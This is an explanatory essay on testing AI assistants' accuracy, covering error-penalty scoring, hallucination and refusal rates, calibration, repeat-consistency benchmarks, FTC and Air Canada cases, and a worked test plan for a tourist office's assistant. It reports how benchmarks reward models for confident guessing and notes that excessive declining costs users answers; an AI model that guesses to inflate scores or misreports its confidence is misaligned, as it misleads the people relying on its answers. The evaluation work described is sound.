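
Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. A model that answers can then expect, on average:

p − (1 − p)L

This is positive only if p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen level of confidence t, the examiner sets t = L / (1 + L), which gives:

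L = t / (1 − t)

The penalty for an error is 1 point if t is 0.5, 3 points if t is 0.75, and 9 points if t is 0.9. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives 2 points for 0.75.) With a 3-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering, while one that is 70% likely to be right loses 0.2.

Some exams for people already deduct marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. The old SAT deducted a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. By the formula, that sets t at 20%, the chance that a blind guess is right. Blind guessing therefore gained nothing on average, but a candidate who could rule out one option still did better to guess.

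The proposed thresholds go much higher and would be included in the instructions, so that a model could adjust to the penalty. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to use this scoring. They think a few separate tests of guessing would have little influence while hundreds of others reward it.

The right penalty for a wrong answer about whether the bakery is open depends on who is asking. If the AI wrongly says it is open, someone around the corner wastes five minutes, and someone an hour's drive away wastes most of a morning. Wrongly saying it is closed mostly hurts the baker, so a penalty based only on users' annoyance would be too low for that error.

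### Similar accuracy, three times the errors

Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, the questions that Oumi later used to test Google. The comparison shows how much a reader can miss by looking only at a score. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
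| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

On SimpleQA, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost a point, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 out of 100 and o4-mini −51. Declining every question would have scored 0, which is better than either model. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates don't apply to everyday questions such as a shop's opening hours.

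A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in 2026 and repeated the comparison with an extra condition. Without instructions about scoring, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. When instructed never to decline, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, so the model had mostly declined questions it couldn't answer.

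The same instruction also reversed the ranking. Without it, the older model, o4-mini, had the higher accuracy, at 20.6%. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini led by 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini had been ahead only because it guessed more often.

### Newer models guess less

*AA-Omniscience*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has 6,000 questions in six subject areas and penalises wrong answers. The models answer without searching. The main score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0, so answering a question raises the score on average only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right.

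The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, defines it as the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. For example, a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 20, has a hallucination rate of 50%, although it answers only 20% of all the questions wrongly.

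When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. In April 2026, it listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, with 57% right, but Grok 4.20 guessed the least, with the lowest hallucination rate (17%).

By November 2026 the best result was much lower. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that this Google model, then unreleased, had the lowest rate, 4.2%, among models that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. If it got exactly 45% right, it answered about 2% of all questions wrongly and declined nearly 53%, so about 95% of the answers it gave were right. If it got more than 45% right, it made fewer errors and declined fewer questions.

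That is a large improvement in a year, and it helps with everyday lookups, because a model that can detect when it lacks an answer can also detect when to search. It also weakens the argument that scoreboards keep models guessing. Developers reduced guessing while most benchmarks still rewarded it, so the incentive can't be as strong as the argument implies. A public test that penalises errors may have helped, which would support the proposed remedy.

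### What refusals cost

A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model is useful. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, but people who wanted to know when a bakery closes would soon stop asking it. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

The *Nature* paper measured how many right answers a model loses by declining questions it answers inconsistently. The researchers had a model answer each SimpleQA question twice, then asked the same model whether its two answers agreed. The paper gives scores with and without a penalty of 1 point per error, so the difference between them is the share of wrong answers.

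| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

With the check, all four models lost some right answers but avoided a larger number of wrong ones. Gemini benefited least, losing 10 points of accuracy to avoid 19 points of errors. Even for Gemini, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check for every model. When the instructions stated the penalty for an error, the check improved all four models' scores.

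The check can't catch an error that a model makes both times, such as giving a museum's old hours. That may be why 9% of Gemini's answers were still wrong.

How many refusals are acceptable also depends on what other ways the user has to get the answer. Telling a user to ring the bakery helps only when the bakery is open. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that users rarely state how confident they want an assistant to be, so a test that announces its penalty differs from ordinary use in that respect. It also describes its division of replies into right, wrong and declined as deliberately simple.

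That simplicity matters a lot for everyday lookups. The most useful reply about the bakery's Thursday hours may be that its website lists seven to three, but Thursday is a public holiday and the site has no holiday notice. A strict marker might count this as a refusal, even though the user now knows what to ask when phoning the bakery.

### Knowing when to refuse

A penalty works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time when its confidence is 90% will keep answering when it should decline. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models were overconfident. With stated penalties of 3 or 9 points and no consistency check, each scored below zero, which is worse than declining every question.

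A model's stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* tries to teach this by adding a Brier score to the usual reward for a right answer. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the result, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is:

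p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

This is smallest when q equals p, so the model loses points for sounding too sure or too unsure. The researchers report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration.

Calibration alone doesn't tell a user which answers to check. Suppose two assistants each answer 1,000 questions about opening hours and get 900 right. One attaches "90% sure" to every answer, which is perfectly calibrated but no more informative than the average. The other attaches "99% sure" to 800 answers, of which 792 are right, and "54% sure" to the remaining 200, of which 108 are right. It is equally well calibrated, but its users can see which 200 answers they should confirm with the shop.

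The second assistant in effect has one accuracy rate for answers it is sure of and another for answers it isn't, so people can safely act on most of its answers. A licensing exam gives no evidence that a model can separate its answers this way, because examiners count only the chosen options and don't ask how sure the candidate was.

### Right once or right every time

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Researchers describe the results of repeated attempts with two measures that look confusingly alike. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and pass^k is the chance that all k are right. If each attempt is right with probability p, independently of the others, then:

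pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If a model has a 97% chance of answering a question correctly on each of four independent attempts, the chance that at least one answer is correct (pass@k) is more than 99.999%, while the chance that all four are correct (pass^k) is about 88.5%. If the chance on each attempt is 70%, these figures are about 99% and 24%.

Pass@k is a sensible measure when someone can easily check the attempts. A programmer can generate four versions of a program, run the tests and keep the one that works. Someone who gets four different closing times for a bakery would have to go there to find out which is right. Pass^k is more relevant for a service that many people use, because each person sees only one of the attempts.

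Suppose an assistant is right 90% of the time when asked whether a particular bookshop is still in business. An owner who checks once will probably see the correct answer and stop worrying. But if 20 customers ask, there is only about a 12% chance that all of them get the right answer. Something like this may have happened to the Viridian Bookshop in Ohio.

The same average can also come from very different behaviour. One model might always answer the same 97 of 100 questions correctly and miss the other three. Another might have a 97% chance of answering each question correctly. The first model's pass^4 is 97% and the second's is 88.5%. A deployer could find the three questions the first model misses and fix its answers, perhaps by connecting it to a better record. The second model has no particular set of questions to fix, but asking it each question several times and taking the most common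 answer would remove most of its errors.

### Easy questions, asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind on 24 November, tests this kind of consistency with 544 prompts that most people would find easy. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

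The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The variations matter because real users phrase the same question in different ways, which affected the answers in the Oxford trial of medical chatbots.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The five best got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try. The main measure, family pass^4, is much stricter. Rojas (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that a model passes a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top result.

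The five models' family pass@4 was 100%, so they could handle every family, but they didn't do so every time. Weaker models were far less consistent. Across all 18 models, the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

With four attempts at each of four variants, a model needs 16 right answers to pass a family. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would pass about 61% of families (0.97^16 ≈ 0.614). The actual average of 85.8% is much higher, so the errors cluster in certain families.

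At 97% accuracy, a model makes about 0.48 errors per family of 16 answers. If all the errors fall in the 14.2% of families that it fails, each of those contains about 3.4 errors. By this rough calculation, a leading model is right almost four times out of five even in the families where it is unreliable. Someone who tried one of these questions once would probably conclude that the model could handle it.

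This estimate assumes that a pass takes 16 right answers. If it took only four, independent errors would produce a pass rate of 88.5% (0.97^4 ≈ 0.885), slightly above the actual figure, so there would be little sign of clustering. Kelly and colleagues describe the measure as covering both repeated runs and related variants, which fits 16 better.

### What the easy exam leaves out

The test can't measure the error rate on everyday lookups, partly because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd for such a capable system. Easy questions that every model always gets right, which may be the great majority, didn't qualify.

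The five models in that selection step included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer models may do better on the same questions. Some questions were probably also selected by chance. If all five models answer a question correctly 97% of the time, there is still about a 46% chance of at least one error in 20 attempts.

Visual mistakes, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Images appeared in 316 of the 544 prompts, so prompts with images went wrong at least about twice as often as those with only text. Letting the models reason longer also helped much less with images than with text. A question about the bakery's hours normally involves no image, unless the assistant has to read a photo of the notice on the door.

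The models also worked without search or other tools, and each prompt supplied the information they needed. In that respect the test resembles a licensing exam. It might reveal a model that reads a timetable correctly three times and misreads it the fourth, but not a model that looks up the wrong bakery's timetable. A single-turn test suits the researchers' purpose of measuring the model and not the tools around it.

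It does show that very capable models can be unreliable on questions that look trivial, the ones people are least likely to check. The leading models can solve problems far harder than those on the bar exam, yet they still failed about one family in seven. A high score on a hard test therefore doesn't guarantee consistent answers to easy questions, even when the model is plainly able to answer them.

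Engineers have long distinguished between testing a product to find faults and testing it to estimate how often it will fail. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies that distinction to AI and argues that a claim about reliability should specify the users and the conditions of use. Humanity's First Exam is closer to a search for faults, since its designers picked questions that had already caused trouble. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) warns that an estimate of reliability is only as good as the inputs and reference answers behind it. A few hundred ordinary questions from a town's residents would probably turn up fewer strange failures than Humanity's First Exam but would be much better evidence of how often an assistant is wrong about the town's shops.

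## What a deployer may conclude and how to test the rest

Suppose the tourist office in the bakery's town wants an assistant on its website to answer questions about local businesses. A supplier offers one built on a model that scored 96% on MedQA. The office can draw some conclusions from that score before it runs its own tests.

| Possible conclusion | Does the score support it? |
|---|---|
| The model knows a great deal of medicine | Yes, allowing for leaked questions and help from the options |
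| It deserves a trial ahead of a model that scored 60% | Usually |
| It is better than a model that scored 94% | No |
| It gives wrong opening hours less than 5% of the time | No |
| The finished product will find the right bakery | No |
| Nobody needs to check its answers | No |

Exam scores are reasonable for a first screening because the office loses only a few days if it tries out a poor model. A low score is a weaker reason to reject a model when the job is simple. Roig, who works for the AI company Kamiwaza, argues that most business tasks are narrow and repetitive enough for a small model. Roig gave 35 model configurations office chores such as finding files and pulling figures from spreadsheets. Newer Llama and Qwen models didn't always beat their predecessors at these, although they generally had on standard benchmarks. Those models are now old, but the office could still miss a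 cheap and adequate model by shortlisting only the top scorers.

Even with better statistics, a deployer can't work out a model's error rate on opening hours from its exam score. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published a guide to analysing test results. NIST's *New Report*, which announces the guide, separates two kinds of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all questions similar to those, and its estimate has a wider margin of error because the test contains only some of them. Neither covers questions about a bakery, so running MedQA a hundred times would only give a more precise estimate of accuracy on medical exam questions.

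Switching to another public benchmark may not help much. *Measuring what Matters* examined 445 benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks and only 16% came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. That should prevent leaks, but keeping medical questions secret doesn't make them more like everyday ones.

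Official guidance on benchmarks is similarly cautious. In January 2026, NIST drafted advice on automated benchmark tests for organisations that evaluate AI, including deployers. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, acknowledges that such tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". In July, nine countries and the European Union gave more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They want evaluators to record whether a benchmark measures the ability they care about, is only related to it, or predicts the result they want. MedQA is at best related to the ability the tourist office cares about.

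### Claims without tests

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive business practices, has dealt with a claim much like inferring an AI's reliability at the bakery from its exam score. Workado sold an AI-text detector and advertised more than 98% accuracy on all types of text. The FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025) alleges that the model's training had prepared it only for academic writing, whereas customers submitted marketing copy. The detector was right about 53% of the time on non-academic text written by AI.

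Workado settled, so no court ruled on these allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0. It bars the company from advertising how well its detectors work unless it already has competent and reliable evidence.

The comparison with exam scores is inexact because Workado advertised a figure for the job its customers were paying for. A supplier that advertises "96% on MedQA" may be stating a fact, but the advertisement becomes doubtful if it implies that the assistant is about as accurate on questions about opening hours.

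A case closer to the bar exam involved DoNotPay, which called its subscription service "the world's first robot lawyer". In a complaint announced in September 2024, the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service worked at the level of a human lawyer and had not hired lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the settlement, without admitting or denying the allegations.

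The FTC's *Decision and Order* bars DoNotPay from claiming or implying that its service performs like a professional unless the company has competent and reliable evidence. That means tests or other evidence that qualified people have produced and judged objectively, using methods the profession accepts as accurate.

A bar exam pass by the underlying model would probably not support a claim that the service works like a lawyer, because the FTC's complaint was about the documents and advice that the service itself produced. The order doesn't mention exams, and lawyers accept the bar exam only as one of several requirements for licensing a person. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards for such evidence are still developing.

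### A wrong answer with the right link

A deployer can also get into trouble without advertising anything. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer also linked to the airline's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the trip. Moffatt bought tickets for CA$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

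In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The chatbot had linked to the airline's policy page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

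Air Canada never explained how its chatbot worked, so the case isn't evidence about language models. But it does concern an everyday lookup, and the airline could have found the mistake by asking the chatbot a common question and checking the answer against its policy page.

The decision applies less clearly to the bakery. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with Moffatt, and the fare rules were the airline's own. Someone who reads a tourist office's free answer about an independent bakery hasn't bought anything from the office. A wasted walk is also a small loss, and the baker would struggle to prove that a wrong answer lost them a particular sale. So the threat of a lawsuit gives deployers only a weak reason to prevent this kind of error.

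### Which rules are binding

Neither the FTC's orders nor the Canadian decision requires the tourist office to test its assistant. The DoNotPay order lasts at least 20 years and binds that company, its officers and anyone working with it. One commenter wanted the order to require audits before release and throughout the service's life, but the FTC (2025) refused because it considered a ban on unsupported claims sufficient. Other American businesses don't have to follow the order's terms, but they are subject to the same general law against deceptive practices, so the order suggests how the FTC might treat them.

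The Air Canada decision settled one dispute and, as Business Law Today points out, came from a tribunal rather than a court. The guidance from NIST and the international network is voluntary, as is the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology regulator.

In these cases, the binding rules cover what a company claims and whether it takes care over what it tells customers. The guidance on how to test is only advisory. But a deployer that wants to say its assistant is reliable about opening hours will need evidence about opening hours, so in practice the guidance matters to it too.

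### A test for Mill Street

The tourist office should first decide what it wants to know. For example, it might want to know how often the AI is wrong when someone asks whether a local business is open at a certain time. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (August 2026) takes this approach, laying out a four-stage method for building a test around an organisation's own objectives. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.)

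The office then needs questions that people really ask. It can draw 300 at random from its website's search box, emails and phone enquiries, after removing personal details. Staff shouldn't simply pick questions that look difficult. When NIST analysed 22 models' results on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models.

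A random sample will include few holiday questions. If they make up 2% of the total, a sample of 300 will contain about six, so the office needs a separate set of perhaps 100 holiday questions. Suppose the assistant is wrong on 4% of ordinary questions and 20% of holiday ones. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 4% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 4.3%. The holiday errors barely raise the average, even though one user in five gets a wrong answer on the holiday itself.

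Small firms also need their own set of test questions, because people ask more often about the museum and the station. The office should draw these firms from a list of local traders, not from the assistant's recommendations. Otherwise the test will miss shops that the assistant wrongly treats as closed, as Empirank's audit would have.

To establish the right answers, someone phones each business on the day the assistant answers. The caller shouldn't know what the assistant said, since someone expecting three o'clock could easily hear "three-ish" as confirmation. If nobody picks up, the caller tries again and then visits. Dropping unreachable shops would make the assistant look more reliable than it is, because those shops probably have the least reliable information online. Staff can be wrong about their own holiday hours, so visiting a few shops on the holiday itself is a useful check on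 the calls.

The office also has to decide in advance how to mark an answer that was right on Monday but wrong by Thursday. The fairest way is probably to judge the assistant on what the shop was planning when the user asked, and to count later changes separately. The office may want to add a reminder to check again.

### Testing the whole product

The test must use the product that visitors will see, including its search tools, written instructions and map. IMDA calls this output testing, which checks only what the application produces. If the results are poor, the next step is component testing, which checks individual parts, such as the search step, to find the cause.

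Organisations have started to test products this way. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot in Singapore that paired 17 deployers with 16 testing firms because most earlier work had looked at models instead of finished applications. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes how the firm and IMDA tested a search assistant for Singapore Airlines.

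The tester should ask each question perhaps five times, in different words and from more than one device, because a single search could easily have missed the false report that the Ohio bookshop had closed. Repeating questions also helps locate the fault. In a NIST comparison, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of puzzles. The models mostly got a given question about a table of penguins right every time or wrong every time, but they were less consistent on questions about logical fallacies.

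But repeats are no substitute for more questions. Suppose the office asks 60 questions five times each and counts this as 300 checks. If the assistant has the wrong bakery, it will probably be wrong all five times, so the last four answers add little. For n questions with m repeats each, the number of independent checks that the results are worth is roughly:

nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation in correctness between answers to the same question, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always all right or all wrong. The 300 answers are worth 100 independent checks if ρ is 0.5, and only 60 if ρ is 1.

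Finally, the tester sorts the answers, keeping abstentions and unsupported answers apart from errors. The results for the 300 ordinary questions might look like this, using the first answer to each:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| Right, and the linked source supports it | 225 |
| Right, but the linked source doesn't support it | 39 |
| Wrongly reports an open business as closed | 5 |
| Wrongly reports a closed business as open, or gives wrong hours | 7 |
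| Declines to answer | 24 |

The assistant gave 12 wrong answers, which is 4% of all questions and 4.3% of the 276 it answered. These two rates would differ much more for an assistant that declined half the questions, so a supplier who quotes an error rate should state which total it uses. People can mark 300 answers by hand. If the office uses another AI model to mark the repeats, the international network advises checking its marks against people's on a representative sample.

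### How many questions are enough

If an assistant's true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect result can't rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 checks this is about 1%. So a perfect score on 300 questions doesn't show that the assistant never makes mistakes, only that it probably makes them less than 1% of the time. When there are some errors, the result is a range:

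| Errors found | True error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | below about 3% |
| 0 of 300 | below about 1% |
| 5 of 100 | about 2% to 11% |
| 12 of 300 | about 2% to 7% |
| 50 of 1,000 | about 4% to 7% |

If an assistant gets five of 100 test questions wrong, its true error rate might be as low as one in 50 or as high as one in nine. The office needs roughly four times as many questions to halve the width of that range.

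These ranges cover only random variation in which questions the office drew. If the questions came from last winter's emails, adding more questions from those emails won't show how the assistant handles summer opening hours.

Requiring a perfect run of 300 before launch would reject many good products. An assistant with a true error rate of 0.5% would complete such a run without an error only about 22% of the time. Before seeing any results, the office should decide how many errors it will accept, because a team that has already announced a launch date will find reasons to excuse a few mistakes.

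### How many errors are too many

A service that answers 10,000 questions a day with a 1% error rate gives 100 wrong answers a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of each wrong answer. IMDA rejects a single standard for all applications because a tool for medical diagnosis needs to be more accurate than one for general customer enquiries. It leaves each organisation to set its own limit.

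The break-even calculation for scoring guesses also gives a rough limit here. If a right answer is worth B to the user and a wrong one costs C, the error rate should be below:

B / (B + C)

Suppose a right answer saves someone a two-minute phone call, and a wrong one wastes half an hour. The limit on the error rate is then 2/32, or about 6%. The invented assistant's 4% is under that, but its range reaches 7%, so the office can't be confident that it meets the limit. For a late-night pharmacy, where a wrong answer might waste two hours of a sick person's time, the limit falls to 2/122, or about 1.6%.

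This calculation leaves out the baker, who bears most of the cost of a false closure. The office should therefore set a separate, stricter limit on those errors.

Some errors are so harmful that they need to be rarer than a test of this size can show. To confirm that an assistant gives a wrong bank phone number less than once in 10,000 answers, the office would need about 30,000 checks without an error. It would do better to have ordinary software copy such numbers from a verified record.

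### The old listing and the busy phone

The formula compares the assistant with having no answer, but visitors already have other sources. The office may have a printed list of opening hours that nobody has updated since spring, or a phone line that is busy all morning. An assistant that is wrong 4% of the time could still be an improvement.

Since the office has already phoned 300 businesses, it can check its old list against the same answers at little extra cost:

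| | List right | List wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant right or declined** | 267 | 21 |
| **Assistant wrong** | 9 | 3 |

The list is wrong for 24 businesses and the assistant for 12. Only the 30 cases where exactly one is wrong help to compare them. The list is wrong in 21 of these and the assistant in 9. If the two were equally likely to be wrong, a split at least that uneven would happen about 4% of the time. This is fairly good evidence that the assistant is wrong less often, although it also left 24 people without an answer.

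The calls also show how well phoning works. If businesses picked up on the first try 70% of the time and gave the right hours in 99% of those calls, 300 of every 1,000 visitors who called would get no answer and seven would get the wrong hours. Of 1,000 who used the assistant, 80 would get no answer and 40 would get the wrong hours. The assistant is better for someone idly planning a walk, but someone about to drive an hour is better off phoning. The office could offer both by printing the business's phone number under each answer.

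### What the test costs

This work takes one person little more than a week. At four minutes each, 300 calls take 20 hours, and checking 1,500 answers, five for each question, takes another 25 hours at a minute each. An organisation may object that it buys a finished model to avoid this work and that public scores are free. NIST notes that automated benchmarks can be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or money. But a week or so of testing is modest for a service that might answer 10,000 questions a day.

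The office can often spend less. If a first batch of 50 questions produces ten errors, the true rate is probably between 11% and 33%, and the office can stop testing and send the product back. Neighbouring towns could share a test if they use the same supplier and have similar businesses. IMDA likewise recommends reusing public tests only if they represent the organisation's own situation.

The objection is stronger for very small deployers. A village museum whose assistant gets ten questions a day can't justify 300 phone calls, but it doesn't need them. Its staff already know the museum's hours, prices and holiday closures, and can check the assistant's answers about them in an afternoon.

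A supplier may already have tested the product on local businesses, which would save the office some work. When reading the supplier's report, the office should ask what the testers were trying to learn, what they didn't test, and the other questions that *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) suggests for any evaluation.

### After the launch

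A test in March is weak evidence of how the system will perform in August. The supplier may switch to a new model, the search engine may rank pages differently, and shops will change owners. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), gives further reasons to keep measuring. Tests before launch mostly take place in controlled conditions, and users behave in ways that testers didn't foresee.

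The office could pick ten of each day's questions at random and phone the businesses involved, which takes about 40 minutes a day. After 30 days it would have 300 new checks. It can't rely on complaints to find false closures, because they rarely produce any.

Suppose the assistant normally gets 1% wrong, or about three errors a month, and an update raises this to 4%, or about 12. If the office investigates whenever it finds eight or more errors, it will catch the change in the first full month about 91% of the time and raise a false alarm in about 1% of normal months. Rao and colleagues list the best monitoring frequency as an open question. A busier service could make more calls to find problems sooner.

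Using fresh questions each day matters because a fixed set stops being a fair test once people work towards it. If the supplier knows which 300 businesses the office checks, it can correct those records and leave the rest alone. The office can still repeat the original set after each update, since a question the system used to answer correctly and now gets wrong is an easy place to start looking for the fault.
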